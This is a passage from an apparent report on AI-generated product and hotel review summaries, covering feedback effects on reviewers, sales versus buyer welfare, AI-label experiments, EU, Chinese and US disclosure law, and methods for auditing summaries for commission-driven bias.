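Strongly negative reviews might fall because unhappy guests stopped writing, or because the summary helped people choose, so fewer guests were unhappy. The same team favors the second explanation in *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which also compares TripAdvisor with Expedia. They report that ratings became less spread out, that reviewers sounded more certain, and that the benefit was greater at hotels where guests were more uncertain to begin with.

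The two papers also disagree about whether reviewers imitate the summaries. *The Effect of Review Summary* finds that later reviews became more like the summaries in topic, tone and length. Inexperienced reviewers copied the topics most clearly. The other paper finds no imitation. The summaries were strongly positive, averaging 0.87 on VADER's sentiment scale from −1 to +1, so if reviewers copy them, ratings could rise without any guest having a better stay.

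Reviewers on other sites reacted differently again. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, studied two large Chinese travel platforms. On one, where the summaries covered only the text of reviews, a larger share of reviews then included photos, and text-only reviews contained more new content. On the other, where the summaries covered both text and images, a smaller share of reviews then included photos, but those photos were more novel. Zhou and colleagues think reviewers want to stand out from the summary and avoid repeating it.

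Sun and Tong (2026), in *Amplifying or Muting?*, found that summaries increased rather than reduced the number of later reviews for women's sweaters on Amazon, and had no significant effect on ratings. For sweaters with controversial reviews, the increase in volume was larger and the effect on ratings was less favorable. Higher sales could reconcile the increase in reviews with the TripAdvisor result. If 100 buyers become 116 and the share who write a review falls from 10% to 9%, the number of reviews still rises from 10 to 10.4.

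### How a faithful summary becomes rosier

Suppose the kettle with the sticking lid gets 100 reviews a year, 70 favorable and 30 unfavorable, and its summary reflects this balance exactly. The next year, the summary discourages ten satisfied buyers and ten dissatisfied ones from writing reviews, perhaps because it already mentions the lid. That leaves 60 favorable reviews and 20 unfavorable ones. An accurate summary of those reviews would show that 75% of reviewers like the kettle, up from 70%, although the kettle and its buyers' experiences haven't changed.

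How soon this happens depends on how far back the summarized reviews go. TripAdvisor told PhocusWire that it uses reviews from the past 12 months, while Booking.com uses the past three years. With a 12-month window, the kettle's favorable share would reach 72% after six months and 75% after a year. With a three-year window, it would reach only 71% after a year and 75% after three years.

The favorable share then stays at 75% unless the rosier summary changes behavior again. It might silence more unhappy buyers by making them think their experience was unusual. If only 15 of the 30 unhappy buyers wrote reviews, the favorable share would rise to 80%. But a rosier summary might also attract more people who end up disliking the kettle. If 34 of every 100 potential reviewers were unhappy instead of 30, and people stayed silent at the original rates, the share would fall back to about 71%. The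 loop can therefore reinforce or limit itself, and three months of hotel data can't show which happens.

If reviewers avoid repeating what the summary already says, a fault could repeatedly disappear from the summary and return. If the summary mentions a faulty lid, later buyers may not bother to, and the lid could drop off Amazon's list of common themes. The next summary would leave it out, new buyers would be surprised by it, and the complaints would return.

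Comparing the summary with its reviews would not reveal a problem in these cases, because the missing information was never in the reviews. The "effective percent positive" measure that Nosko and Tadelis proposed for eBay would detect some of the loss, because it counts favorable reviews as a share of all purchases. If 1,000 people buy the kettle each year, that share falls from 7% to 6%, while the favorable share of reviews rises from 70% to 75%. But a platform relying on the measure alone would wrongly conclude that the kettle had become worse, so it would have to compare the kettle with products whose summaries had discouraged reviews to a similar extent.

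### What higher sales can't show

A summary can raise sales by saving shoppers effort, helping them find better matches or misleading them. *How AI-Generated Summaries of Reviews are Reshaping E-Commerce With Competing Retailers?*, a theoretical paper, calls the first two the convenience effect (reading reviews takes less effort) and the filtering effect (shoppers make better-informed choices). It finds that one effect strengthens competition between retailers and the other weakens it, and that summaries may intensify price competition when shoppers trust them highly. Buyers could then also gain from lower prices.

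Return to the shop where a good kettle leaves its buyer $20 better off and a bad one $20 worse off. Without a summary, 40 of 100 shoppers buy, and ten of them regret it. A summary then raises sales by 20%:

| How the summary raises sales | Sales | Satisfied buyers | Disappointed buyers | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 40 | 30 | 10 | $400 |
| It saves effort | 48 | 36 | 12 | $480, plus time saved |
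| It improves matches | 48 | 44 | 4 | $800 |
| It misleads | 48 | 30 | 18 | $240 |

A company that looked only at sales would treat the last three rows as equally successful. It could also mistake a useful summary for a failure, because useful summaries can reduce sales. For example, if a summary warned that a kettle's handle comes off, some shoppers would rightly decide not to buy a kettle.

Browsing data help a little. *The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency* studied two Chinese deal sites and found that product summaries led shoppers to decide faster and hesitate less. This finding and the drop in review reading on Trip.com both fit the effort explanation, but people who have just read something misleading may also decide quickly. In the 70-person test described earlier, the readers' speed would not have shown that the summaries misreported the reviews.

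### Returns, later ratings and repeat purchases

Outcomes after the purchase are more informative. In the example, the share of disappointed buyers stays at 25% if the summary only saves effort, falls to 8% if it matches buyers to products better, and rises to 38% if it misleads them.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments with generative AI at a large cross-border retailer, none of them on review summaries. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3%, compared with an automated message that no live help was available. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2.1%. The gains came from more people buying, not from larger orders.

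Fang and colleagues worried that persuasive or invented text might explain the extra sales, so they checked returns and ratings. Returns fell by 3.9% with the AI-written descriptions. The share of ratings with four or five stars rose by 4.5% with the chatbot, though the evidence for this is weaker. Neither result is what one would expect if the tools had increased sales mainly by misleading people. One of the researchers worked for the retailer, and two others consulted for it.

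Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, similarly found that an assistant that answered viewers' questions on a Chinese livestream shopping platform raised sales by 3% and cut the return rate by about 12.6%.

These results show that AI can increase sales without increasing returns, but they may not apply to review summaries. An assistant can answer a shopper's own question, while a summary gives every shopper the same selection of information. Also, the chatbot and the descriptions in Fang and colleagues' experiments covered goods that the retailer sold itself, which it has more reason to describe accurately than other sellers' goods.

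Returns, later ratings and repeat purchases each miss some dissatisfied customers. Many people won't return a cheap kettle with an annoying lid, and a hotel guest can't return a stay. Fang and colleagues counted returns for a year, which would miss a kettle that fails after 14 months. Later ratings cover only buyers who choose to write, and the summary may affect that choice, as it seems to have done on TripAdvisor. A platform could avoid this by asking a random sample of buyers whether they would buy the same thing again. Repeat purchase rates include people who never complain, but they change slowly, and a disappointed customer may stay because she has no better shop to go to.

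Among studies of review summaries, Cheng and colleagues come closest to measuring satisfaction after purchase because they track later ratings, but they can't tell whether buyers who post no rating are satisfied. Wang and Wang use estimated sales, and the placement experiment measures only purchase intentions. The Trip.com experiment reports purchases and browsing. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, a nine-month experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-buying site, follows people from dealer consultations to purchases. None of these studies includes product returns or repeat purchases among its main results.

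Retailers already have the records needed to test whether summaries change how often customers return what they buy. *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales* (Choi, Kim and Seo, 2026), a study of requests for reviews, used an apparel retailer's data linking individual customers' purchases, reviews and returns. A shop with similar records could hide its summaries from a random group of customers and compare that group's return rate with that of other customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in returns from 5% to 5.5% of orders, it would need about 31,000 orders in each group, which a large marketplace could collect in a day.

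## Do labels and disclosure rules make summaries more honest?

Labeling a summary as AI-written doesn't show shoppers whether it is accurate. In a large experiment on a car-buying site, adding such a label to balanced summaries roughly halved purchases, while adding it to one-sided summaries left purchases almost unchanged. A rule that requires only an AI label could therefore reward platforms for leaving out complaints. European and Chinese law both require AI labels of some kind, while American law focuses more on whether the text misleads people.

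### Four things a platform could disclose

A platform could disclose that AI wrote the summary, how it chose the reviews, how it earns money, or the reviews themselves. Each disclosure would help readers notice different distortions.

| What the platform discloses | Chosen distortion it could expose | By-products it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the text | None directly | Warns of possible errors, but not where they are |
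| How it chose the reviews | One-sided selection | Small samples and missing rare complaints |
| How it earns money | A motive to distort, but not whether it did | None |
| The reviews themselves | Any mismatch, if the reader checks | Any mismatch, if the reader checks, but not fake reviews |

The first kettle's summary drew on 40 of its 100 reviews. A line giving those two numbers would warn shoppers that most reviewers' opinions were missing. Google discloses that its review summaries in search ads are "positive only", but on a help page that few people who see the ads will open.

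Disclosing how the platform earns money could turn some naive readers into sophisticated ones. In the original kettle example, the shop's best policy is to praise every kettle when more than 60% of shoppers are naive. Suppose 80% are naive, and a notice about commissions reduces that to 70%. The shop still praises everything, so the notice helps only the ten shoppers in 100 who learned from it, who each avoid an average loss of $8. If the notice reduced the naive share to 55%, the shop would switch to praising 3/7 of the bad kettles, and even shoppers who never read the notice would stop losing money on average.

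A notice may do little until it reaches enough people. In an e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people chose a promoted book despite a warning and a "Sponsored" label.

### When hidden reviews reappear

Some online shops had deleted nearly all the one-, two- and three-star reviews of their own products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, made them show negative reviews. In *Delete to Compete*, McAlvanah (2026), who works at the FTC, followed the shops for the next two to four months, using data on more than 100,000 product variants.

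He had predicted that sales would fall, and he estimates the effect at 40–43%, with a larger effect for low-quality products. The share of orders that led to a refund fell by 9%, which suggests that buyers had a better idea of what they were getting. These shops may have had unusually bad reviews to hide, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. It could also grow over time.

The two figures together show that bad reviews only roughly separate buyers who would want a refund from those who wouldn't. Suppose the shops had 1,000 orders and 100 refunds before the change. If sales fell by 40%, they would have had 600 orders and about 55 refunds afterward. The 400 lost orders would have led to the other 45 refunds, a rate of 11%, compared with 9% for the orders that remained. The reviews put off people who were somewhat more likely to want a refund, but most of them would have kept the product.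 Some of those would have regretted the purchase without asking for a refund, and others would have been happy with it.

A shop that has to show its bad reviews could still put a one-sided AI summary above them. Trip.com users who saw a summary spent less effort on the reviews below it, so some shoppers would never reach the bad reviews.

### An AI label on a car site

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose, Lee and Oh, tested summaries and labels together on a leading car-selling platform in Asia. The experiment ran from 20 November 2024 to 30 August 2025 and randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups. One group saw no summary. The other six each saw either a balanced summary or one that listed only strengths, with the label "AI-Generated", the label "Human Editor-Generated" or no label.

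The balanced summaries listed strengths and weaknesses under separate headings. For one car, the strengths were a roomy interior and a comfortable ride, and the weaknesses were that it was expensive to buy and maintain and hard to park in a city. The average car cost about $62,000, and users could ask for a consultation with a dealer before buying.

| Summary | Users | Dealer appointments | Purchases | Purchases per 10,000 users |
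|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21,153 | 1,741 | 60 | 28 |
| Balanced, no label | 21,722 | 1,752 | 70 | 32 |
| Balanced, human label | 21,807 | 1,709 | 97 | 44 |
| Balanced, AI label | 22,571 | 2,164 | 38 | 17 |
| One-sided, no label | 21,830 | 1,934 | 85 | 39 |
| One-sided, human label | 21,824 | 1,905 | 110 | 50 |
| One-sided, AI label | 21,727 | 1,768 | 87 | 40 |

Adding the AI label to a balanced summary increased dealer appointments per user by about 19% and reduced purchases per user by 48%. The platform sold fewer cars to users who saw the labeled summary than to those who saw no summary.

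Adding an AI label to positive-only summaries reduced appointments by about 8% and hardly changed purchases. Choi, Ghose, Lee and Oh describe the label as boosting purchases for these summaries, but purchases were higher only in comparison with balanced summaries that also had the label.

For both kinds of summary, purchases were highest when the summary was labeled as human-written. If AI wrote those summaries, the label was false, and a platform that did the same would be deceiving its customers.

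### Why would the label reduce sales?

Choi, Ghose, Lee and Oh think the AI label made the summaries more believable. They suggest that people assume AI has processed many reviews, so they take both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. The strengths give people a reason to talk to a dealer, and the weaknesses give them something to ask about. When buyers are about to spend $62,000, the weaknesses matter more, because people tend to dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain.

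The label's effects on both appointments and purchases were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this account because AI would have had more to process. The effects were also stronger for cars with higher ratings, perhaps because a credible complaint stands out more against a good reputation. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show what shoppers believed. People who made an appointment may also have learned from the dealer that the weaknesses were real.

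If the label did make true complaints more believable, the lost sales aren't necessarily a failure. Someone who realizes before buying that a car won't fit her parking space has gained from the summary. The researchers warn that a blanket labeling rule could hurt "platform economics", but a regulator would also want to know whether the people who didn't buy were better off. The experiment doesn't show whether they were, because it followed users only as far as the purchase.

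### How reliable is the result?

Holtz praised the experiment for running so long and for linking the design of summaries to actual sales, but he objected that what the researchers call the "AI disclosure paradox" seems to depend on only a couple of the groups. With so many groups, some differences will look meaningful by chance. He also noted that the simple comparisons ignore correlations in the data, and he asked whether the statistical models should allow for correlation among people looking at the same car.

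Seven groups form 21 pairs, so two outcomes give 42 possible comparisons. About two of these would pass the usual 5% test even if summaries and labels had no effect. The difference between 38 and 70 purchases would arise by chance about once in a thousand tries. This result is borderline, because a strict correction for 42 comparisons lowers the threshold from 5% to about one in 840. The difference between 38 and the 87 purchases with a one-sided AI-labeled summary is much less likely to be due to chance.

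The correlation among shoppers looking at the same car is probably less serious. Because the experiment assigned users at random, shoppers interested in a popular model should have ended up in every group. The result could still depend on a few models whose summaries listed especially off-putting weaknesses.

The label's true effect on balanced summaries could also be much smaller or larger than 48%, because few people bought a car. The whole experiment had only 547 buyers, and the 95% range for the group with 38 purchases is about 27 to 52.

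Holtz suggested a model that estimates separate effects for having a summary, making it one-sided and adding each label, then tests whether the labels work differently on one-sided text. The raw counts give a rough answer. Across both kinds of summary, AI-labeled versions led to 125 purchases and unlabeled ones to 155. That difference could plausibly be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that AI labels reduce sales in general. There is stronger evidence that the AI label affected the two kinds of summary differently, since a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

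### How a label rule could discourage balance

Suppose the car site earns a commission of $600 per sale, a made-up figure. Switching from balanced to one-sided summaries would add about seven sales per 10,000 users without AI labels, worth roughly $4,000, and about 23 with them, worth roughly $14,000. A law that required the label but not balance would therefore more than triple the commission the site loses by mentioning weaknesses.

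This is an inference from one experiment, in which the researchers chose the summaries and the platform didn't respond to any law. A platform could also remove its summaries, since people who saw none bought more cars than people who saw balanced AI-labeled ones. Or it could pay human editors. If a genuine human label sold as well as the one in the experiment, editing would bring in about $17,000 more per 10,000 users than a balanced AI-labeled summary. That might pay for editors at a site with a few thousand car models, but not at a shop with millions of cheap products.

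Current practice doesn't yet show platforms moving in one direction. Choi, Ghose, Lee and Oh list Amazon as an example of balanced summaries with an AI label, and the electronics retailer Newegg as one of one-sided summaries with a label. The car retailer CarMax has one-sided summaries and Apple's App Store has balanced ones, both without a label. If an AI label made balanced summaries as costly to a platform selling a $40 kettle as they seem to be to one selling a $62,000 car, Amazon would have a strong reason to copy Newegg. But a complaint in a summary probably matters less to a buyer who can lose at most $40.

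Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring balance as well as a label, though such a rule could have the same mixed effects on welfare as the honesty rule in Peitz and Sobolev's model.

### Labels in European and Chinese law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but didn't change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The amendment did give generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That extension has now expired.

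The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the duty to mark output covers AI-generated summaries of text. But the mark only has to be readable by software. The provider must also make a detection tool available, so a shopper who suspects that AI wrote a product summary could check, but she would see no label on the page. A hidden mark is unlikely to put anyone off a balanced summary or make anyone more careful.

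Article 50 requires a visible label on AI-written text only when a company publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission says that advertisements and product descriptions usually fall outside this category, unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. If authorities treat review summaries like product descriptions, most won't need a visible label.

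The exception for safety could encourage platforms to leave out warnings. A summary that praises the kettle's looks would need no label, but one that warns that the handle comes off when the kettle is full of boiling water might need one, so a platform could avoid the label by omitting the warning. Neither the guidelines, which aren't binding, nor any court has settled this case.

A company can skip the visible label if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just the grammar. No shop could do this for millions of summaries that change as new reviews arrive.

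The European Commission exempts systems that only select or rank existing content, so a shop could have AI pick out five glowing reviews and show them word for word without marking them. It also exempts very short outputs such as single words and interface labels, which probably covers the "ease of use" buttons under Amazon's summaries. A separate rule requires chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

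Other EU laws come closer to regulating the content of summaries. One prohibits traders from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, including by omission, whether or not the text has an AI mark. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose the main factors that determine which content they recommend, but this rule covers recommender systems and may not extend to how a summarizer selects reviews.

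China's labeling measures took effect in September 2025. They require the online services they cover to put both explicit and implicit labels on AI-generated content, according to *When AI Disclosure Backfires*. People can see or hear explicit labels, while implicit ones are in the file's data. The visible label in the car experiment is therefore closer to what Chinese law requires than to Europe's hidden mark.

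### The American rule on reviews

The United States has no general requirement to label AI-written text. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), 16 CFR Part 465, instead bans practices such as writing or buying fake reviews. It took effect on 21 October 2024 and was still in force two years later, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). In December 2025 the agency warned companies that a court could fine them up to $53,088 per violation, as the template for its *Warning Letter* (2025) shows.

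The rule fits AI summaries badly because it was written for individual reviews. It defines a consumer review as an evaluation that a consumer, or someone posing as one, submits to a site. A summary that a platform writes itself doesn't meet that definition.

A review summary might count as a consumer testimonial, which is a promotional message that people are likely to take as a customer's opinion or experience. A business may not publish a testimonial about its own products if it knows, or should know, that the testimonial misrepresents the customer's experience. "Customers love the lid" could break this rule if customers had complained about the lid. But the ban covers only testimonials about the business itself or what it sells, so it may not apply when Amazon summarizes reviews of an outside seller's kettle. The rule would then cover only the summaries for products Amazon sells itself,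 which Zhai and Ching found to be less flattering than those for outside sellers' products.

Platforms aren't liable under this part of the rule for fake reviews that they merely host. FTC staff say that this exemption still applies if a site averages star ratings, but they don't address written summaries. The exemption may not cover those, because the rule defines hosting as providing the technology that lets people see reviews that consumers have submitted, and a summarizer writes new text, though a platform could argue that a summary is just an average in words. Staff also say that the exemption ends when a business features reviews in advertising, so it probably wouldn't protect review summaries inside search ads.

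The rule also bars a business from hiding reviews of its products because they are negative while implying that it shows most or all reviews. A one-sided summary above a complete list of reviews doesn't hide any reviews in the rule's sense. Even listing every five-star review first doesn't break the rule, according to FTC staff, though it could break the broader law against deception if it made negative reviews hard to find.

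### When is a rosy summary deceptive?

That broader law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

Suppose a shop's summary of the kettle reads "Customers love its fast boil and elegant design" and leaves out the handle that comes off.

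The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give the example of a camping retailer whose product pages show star ratings and customer reviews. This display implies that the page accurately reflects what its reviewers think. A summary that begins with "Customers" arguably implies the same thing. The Guides also tell advertisers not to organize or edit reviews of their products in ways that misrepresent consumers' opinions. The Guides explain how the FTC interprets the law but aren't binding.

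**Would a reasonable shopper be misled?** Under the Guides, a disclosure should be difficult to miss, and online it should be unavoidable. The shop could reply that the complaints about the handle are in the reviews below, but a complaint on the fourth page of reviews meets neither standard.

Almost anyone would want to know about a handle that can spill boiling water, so omitting it from the summary is probably material. Omitting two complaints about the color would be much less likely to change a purchase. The company's own tests could be useful evidence, especially if they showed that sales fell when the summary mentioned the handle.

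Under Section 5, the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so a distortion that is a by-product of the summarizer's design can be as unlawful as a deliberate one. Intent matters more under the review rule, where courts can impose civil penalties only for knowing violations.

The case would be much weaker against a slight tilt across many summaries, such as the one Zhai and Ching found for suspect products. Even if the tilt affected many sales in total, the agency would struggle to show that it misled a reasonable shopper about any one product. The agency would also first have to detect the tilt by comparing large numbers of summaries with the reviews they summarize.

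*FTC's New Rule on Consumer Reviews*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, advises clients to check that AI summaries reflect actual feedback and to disclose that AI was involved. The rule itself requires neither step.

### Which disclosures are enough?

Some distortions are deceptive even when a company clearly discloses them. In one example from the FTC's Guides, a website ranks wireless headphones and takes money from manufacturers to rank their products higher. Disclosing the payments isn't enough, because they determine the rankings. If the site earns only a commission when readers follow its links, it can keep its rankings but must disclose the commission clearly.

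By the same reasoning, a label probably wouldn't make a seemingly neutral comparison lawful if a kettle maker could pay for 50 of its 60 words. But a platform that wrote the comparison independently and earned the same commission on every kettle might need to disclose only the commission, or perhaps nothing. The Guides require disclosure when a significant minority of the audience doesn't expect a connection that could affect how much they trust the message. Most people expect a shop to profit from its sales, but fewer may expect it to earn more from one kettle than from another.

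Vague disclaimers are unlikely to help. The FTC tested advertisements in which customers described unusually good results, with a prominent notice such as "Results not typical". The notices didn't do enough to stop people from thinking the results were normal. A warning that an AI summary may contain mistakes could fail for the same reason, since readers still wouldn't know what the summary got wrong. Quan and Shen also doubt that disclosure alone would solve the problem they found on TripAdvisor.

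For those advertisements, the Guides recommend stating what customers can generally expect, such as "most families save 10% on their utility bills". A summary of a kettle's reviews could similarly include that 70 of 100 reviewers liked it and eight complained about the lid. Amazon already shows counts like these, but only after a click. Under the Guides, a disclosure that readers must click to see isn't clear and conspicuous.

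## Can outsiders audit a platform's summaries?

Anyone can count the complaints a summary leaves out, but outsiders can rarely show that the platform left them out to make money. An audit is a test by someone other than the summary's makers. The auditor needs the summaries and the reviews behind them, and should choose a standard of accuracy, such as proportional coverage or usefulness to a buyer, before seeing any results. To learn anything about motive, the auditor also needs a comparison in which only the platform's financial interest changes.

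### Changing only the commission

Suppose an auditor runs a platform's summarizer many times on the same 100 kettle reviews, with a commission of 5% in half the runs and 15% in the other half. The repetition is necessary because language models word things differently on each run. If the summaries mention the kettle's sticking lid less often at 15%, the commission must be the reason. The auditor could test ownership the same way, by listing the kettle as the platform's own stock in half the runs.

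An auditor who changes the commission on a kettle and checks whether the summary changes can miss some bias. If the summarizer never receives the commission as an input, the change has no effect, and the platform would pass even if it had chosen that summarizer because its favorable summaries sold more kettles. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the live version with the versions the company rejected and find out which measure the company used to choose between them.

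Outsiders can't set a platform's commission or run its summarizer, so they have to wait for its incentives to change. When Amazon replaces an outside seller as a product's main seller, the reviews stay almost the same, so an auditor could compare the summaries from just before and just after. If a platform raised its commission on kettles but not on toasters, the auditor could compare how the summaries changed for each. Either way, the auditor would need to have saved the old summaries.

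### TourMart, an audit of travel agents

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applies a paired comparison to AI travel agents in small simulated markets with three to five hotels, two or three airlines and up to six travelers. A language model acts as the booking site's agent, with instructions to maximize commission, and writes a message recommending a package of flight and hotel. A second model plays the same traveler twice, reading that message one time and a bare template with the same package's price, commission rate and extras the other.

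After each reading, the traveler model rates how well the package seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, and how much risk and urgency it perceives. A fixed rule then decides whether the traveler books. She books if

(u − p) + b(0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency) ≥ τb.

Here u is what the package is worth to her, p is its price, b is her budget, and τ sets how much she must gain before she books. The message can add or subtract at most 5% of her budget.

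Suppose a traveler with a $2,000 budget wants to gain at least $100, and the package is worth $60 more than it costs. The template has a trust score of 0.9 and a fit score of zero, which adds $27 and brings the total to $87, so she declines. The sales message has the same trust score and a fit score of 0.5, which adds $57 and brings the total to $117, so she books.

Liu used Qwen2.5-7B to write the messages and two other models to play the travelers. The main test covers 143 pairs in which the traveler was close to booking.

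| Model playing the traveler | Booked after the sales message | Booked after the template | Booked only after the sales message | Booked only after the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81 | 70 | 12 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 87 | 5 | 0 |

The sales messages raised bookings by 7.7 percentage points with the Qwen traveler, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The 3.5-point rise with the Llama traveler could be due to chance, but a later run with 270 pairs found a 3.0-point rise that was less likely to be.

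An ordinary conversion test compares booking rates under two versions of an agent. The versions may recommend different hotels, so the test can't distinguish steering from better matches. TourMart holds the package fixed, so the match can't improve and any extra bookings must come from the message. But this also means TourMart can't detect an agent that steers travelers through its choice of hotel.

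The comparison also changes more than the commission, because it tests sales prose against a bare template that states the commission rate. Almost any fluent recommendation might beat that template, even one from an agent that earned no commission. Liu's simulator can also instruct the agent to maximize the traveler's welfare, but the paired test didn't use messages written under that instruction. Comparing those with the commission messages would come much closer to isolating the effect of the agent's motive.

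The choice of model and the method of pairing the data also make the 7.7-point figure uncertain. The model that wrote the messages failed one of TourMart's own quality checks, because 56% of its responses were refusals or hedges and the limit was 20%. A model that refused or hedged less might steer more. Liu also notes that pairing the same data more strictly gives 409 pairs and different effects.

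Liu suggests that a company could report "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That figure would overstate the effect on a real site, because the test includes only travelers who were close to booking. If such travelers accounted for a tenth of all sessions and nobody else responded to the message, the figure would be about 0.8 per 100. The travelers were also models, and no real booking site took part. TourMart is so far better evidence that such an audit can be done than that any company steers its customers.

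### Putting a price on a sentence

An auditor also has to decide how to measure the effect of a change in wording. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) show in *A Cue's Hidden Price* why counting choices can mislead. They asked AI shopping agents to choose between two matched products, one of which had an extra sentence in its description, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. The two products carried the sentence equally often and appeared first equally often.

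At equal prices, the agents chose the product with the extra sentence at least 95% of the time for six of the additions, which made all six look equally powerful. The team then raised that product's price until the agents chose it only half the time. The price increases ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, which would be 64 cents to $8.56 on a $40 kettle.

Auditors could estimate the monetary value of a softened complaint in the same way, by asking people to choose between two kettles whose summaries describe the same lid differently. The estimate would also help a regulator compare the harm with a penalty. Auditors would need to handle the order of the options as carefully as in the original study, because AI agents tend to pick whichever product is listed first. If each kettle came first equally often, an agent that always did this would choose each one half the time and appear indifferent.

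### How many summaries does an audit need?

Suppose auditors want to know whether a platform hides complaints about products that earn it a high commission. They select products where at least 5% of reviewers make the same complaint, and they record whether each product's summary mentions it. Summaries of low-commission products mention the complaint 30% of the time. The auditors want to be able to detect a difference of five percentage points between high- and low-commission products.

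A standard rule of thumb gives the number of summaries needed in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

An audit that compares two groups of summaries needs about n = 16p(1 − p)/d² summaries per group, where p is the base rate and d is the difference to detect. The factor of 16 is chosen so that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.05, n is 16 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 1,340. An exact calculation for a fall from 30% to 25% gives about 1,250. Halving the difference quadruples the number needed, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 33,600 summaries per group.

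Checking errors increase the number of summaries an audit needs. If a program misreads one summary in ten, in either direction, the five-point difference shrinks to four points in the results, and the audit needs about 2,240 summaries per group.

Auditors need a much smaller sample if they can run the summarizer on the same reviews at both commission rates and compare each pair of summaries. If the higher commission removes the complaint from 6% of summaries and adds it to 1%, about 220 pairs are enough. If the summarizer is erratic, so that 15% lose the complaint and 10% gain it, the audit needs about 780 pairs. A regulator with access to the system could therefore learn more from a few hundred products than an outsider could from thousands.

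A large sample doesn't make two groups of products comparable. High-commission products may attract different buyers or more fake reviews, so even a precisely measured difference between them and other products might have nothing to do with the commission. Zhai and Ching had the same difficulty when they compared Amazon's own products with those of outside sellers.

### When does an audit deter distortion?

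If a distortion earns a platform g, and the platform faces a penalty F with probability q, distortion stops paying when

qF > g.

Suppose a platform earns $10 million a year by softening complaints in its summaries. A regulator audits one platform in ten each year, and each audit has the 80% chance of detection described above. The yearly chance of being caught is then 8%, so the penalty must exceed $125 million to make the softening unprofitable on average.

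Wrongly accusing honest platforms weakens the deterrent. The same audit would wrongly find hidden complaints at an honest platform about 2.5% of the time, or 0.25% a year with one audit every ten years. Honesty therefore lowers the yearly risk of a penalty by 7.75 points instead of eight, so the penalty has to be about $129 million. If auditors accused honest platforms as often as dishonest ones, no penalty would be large enough to deter dishonesty.

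European fines can be large enough to deter distortion. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for a platform with a turnover of $10 billion (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission has fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). With an 8% chance of detection, a fine of that size would deter a distortion worth up to €44 million a year. But a regulator can fine a platform only if the summary breaks a rule, and it is unclear how many rosy summaries do.

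Penalties can't directly deter a by-product that the company doesn't know about, but they can give it a reason to look for one.

### Platforms that audit their own sellers

Platforms already audit sellers for fake reviews. *The Impact of Platform Audits on the Manipulation of Online Reviews* (Liu, Oliveira and You, 2024) models how much effort they put into these audits. The platform first chooses how much to spend on audits, which determines its chance of catching a seller. The seller sees this and decides how much to fake. A seller who is caught loses a share of current revenue. If the audit misses the fakes, a regulator fines the platform.

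A platform that earns a commission on a seller's revenue loses money by catching the seller using fakes. It pays for the audit and loses its commission on both the extra sales from the fakes and the revenue the seller forfeits as a penalty. Liu and colleagues find that the platform does best by not auditing at all when the regulator's fine is below a certain level. They call this the "Achilles' heel" of self-regulation. With the values from one of their examples, unchecked fakes raise sales, and therefore the platform's commission, by about 22%.

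Liu and colleagues also find that harsher penalties for sellers can make the platform audit less, because it loses more commission each time it catches someone. This finding is less secure. In the model, a seller stops faking altogether once the chance of being caught reaches a threshold, and harsher penalties lower that threshold. With the same example values, raising the penalty from 5% to 50% of revenue lowers the threshold from about 31% to 10%. Liu and colleagues list no outcome in which the platform audits just enough to pass the threshold. If it did, it would avoid the regulator's fine and never have to punish the seller, so harsher penalties would make auditing cheaper.

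Outside pressure is still needed either way, because a platform that stops fake reviews gives up the 22%. Customers can supply some of that pressure. In the model, when the regulator's fine is small, the platform audits more if fake reviews do more damage to shoppers' trust.

A platform has even less reason to audit its own summaries, since it would pay for the audit and lose the sales. An internal audit could also increase the platform's legal risk under rules that punish only knowing violations, because the platform could no longer say it hadn't known. A platform worried about losing customers might still run one, but it would have little reason to publish a bad result.

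### What an auditor can miss

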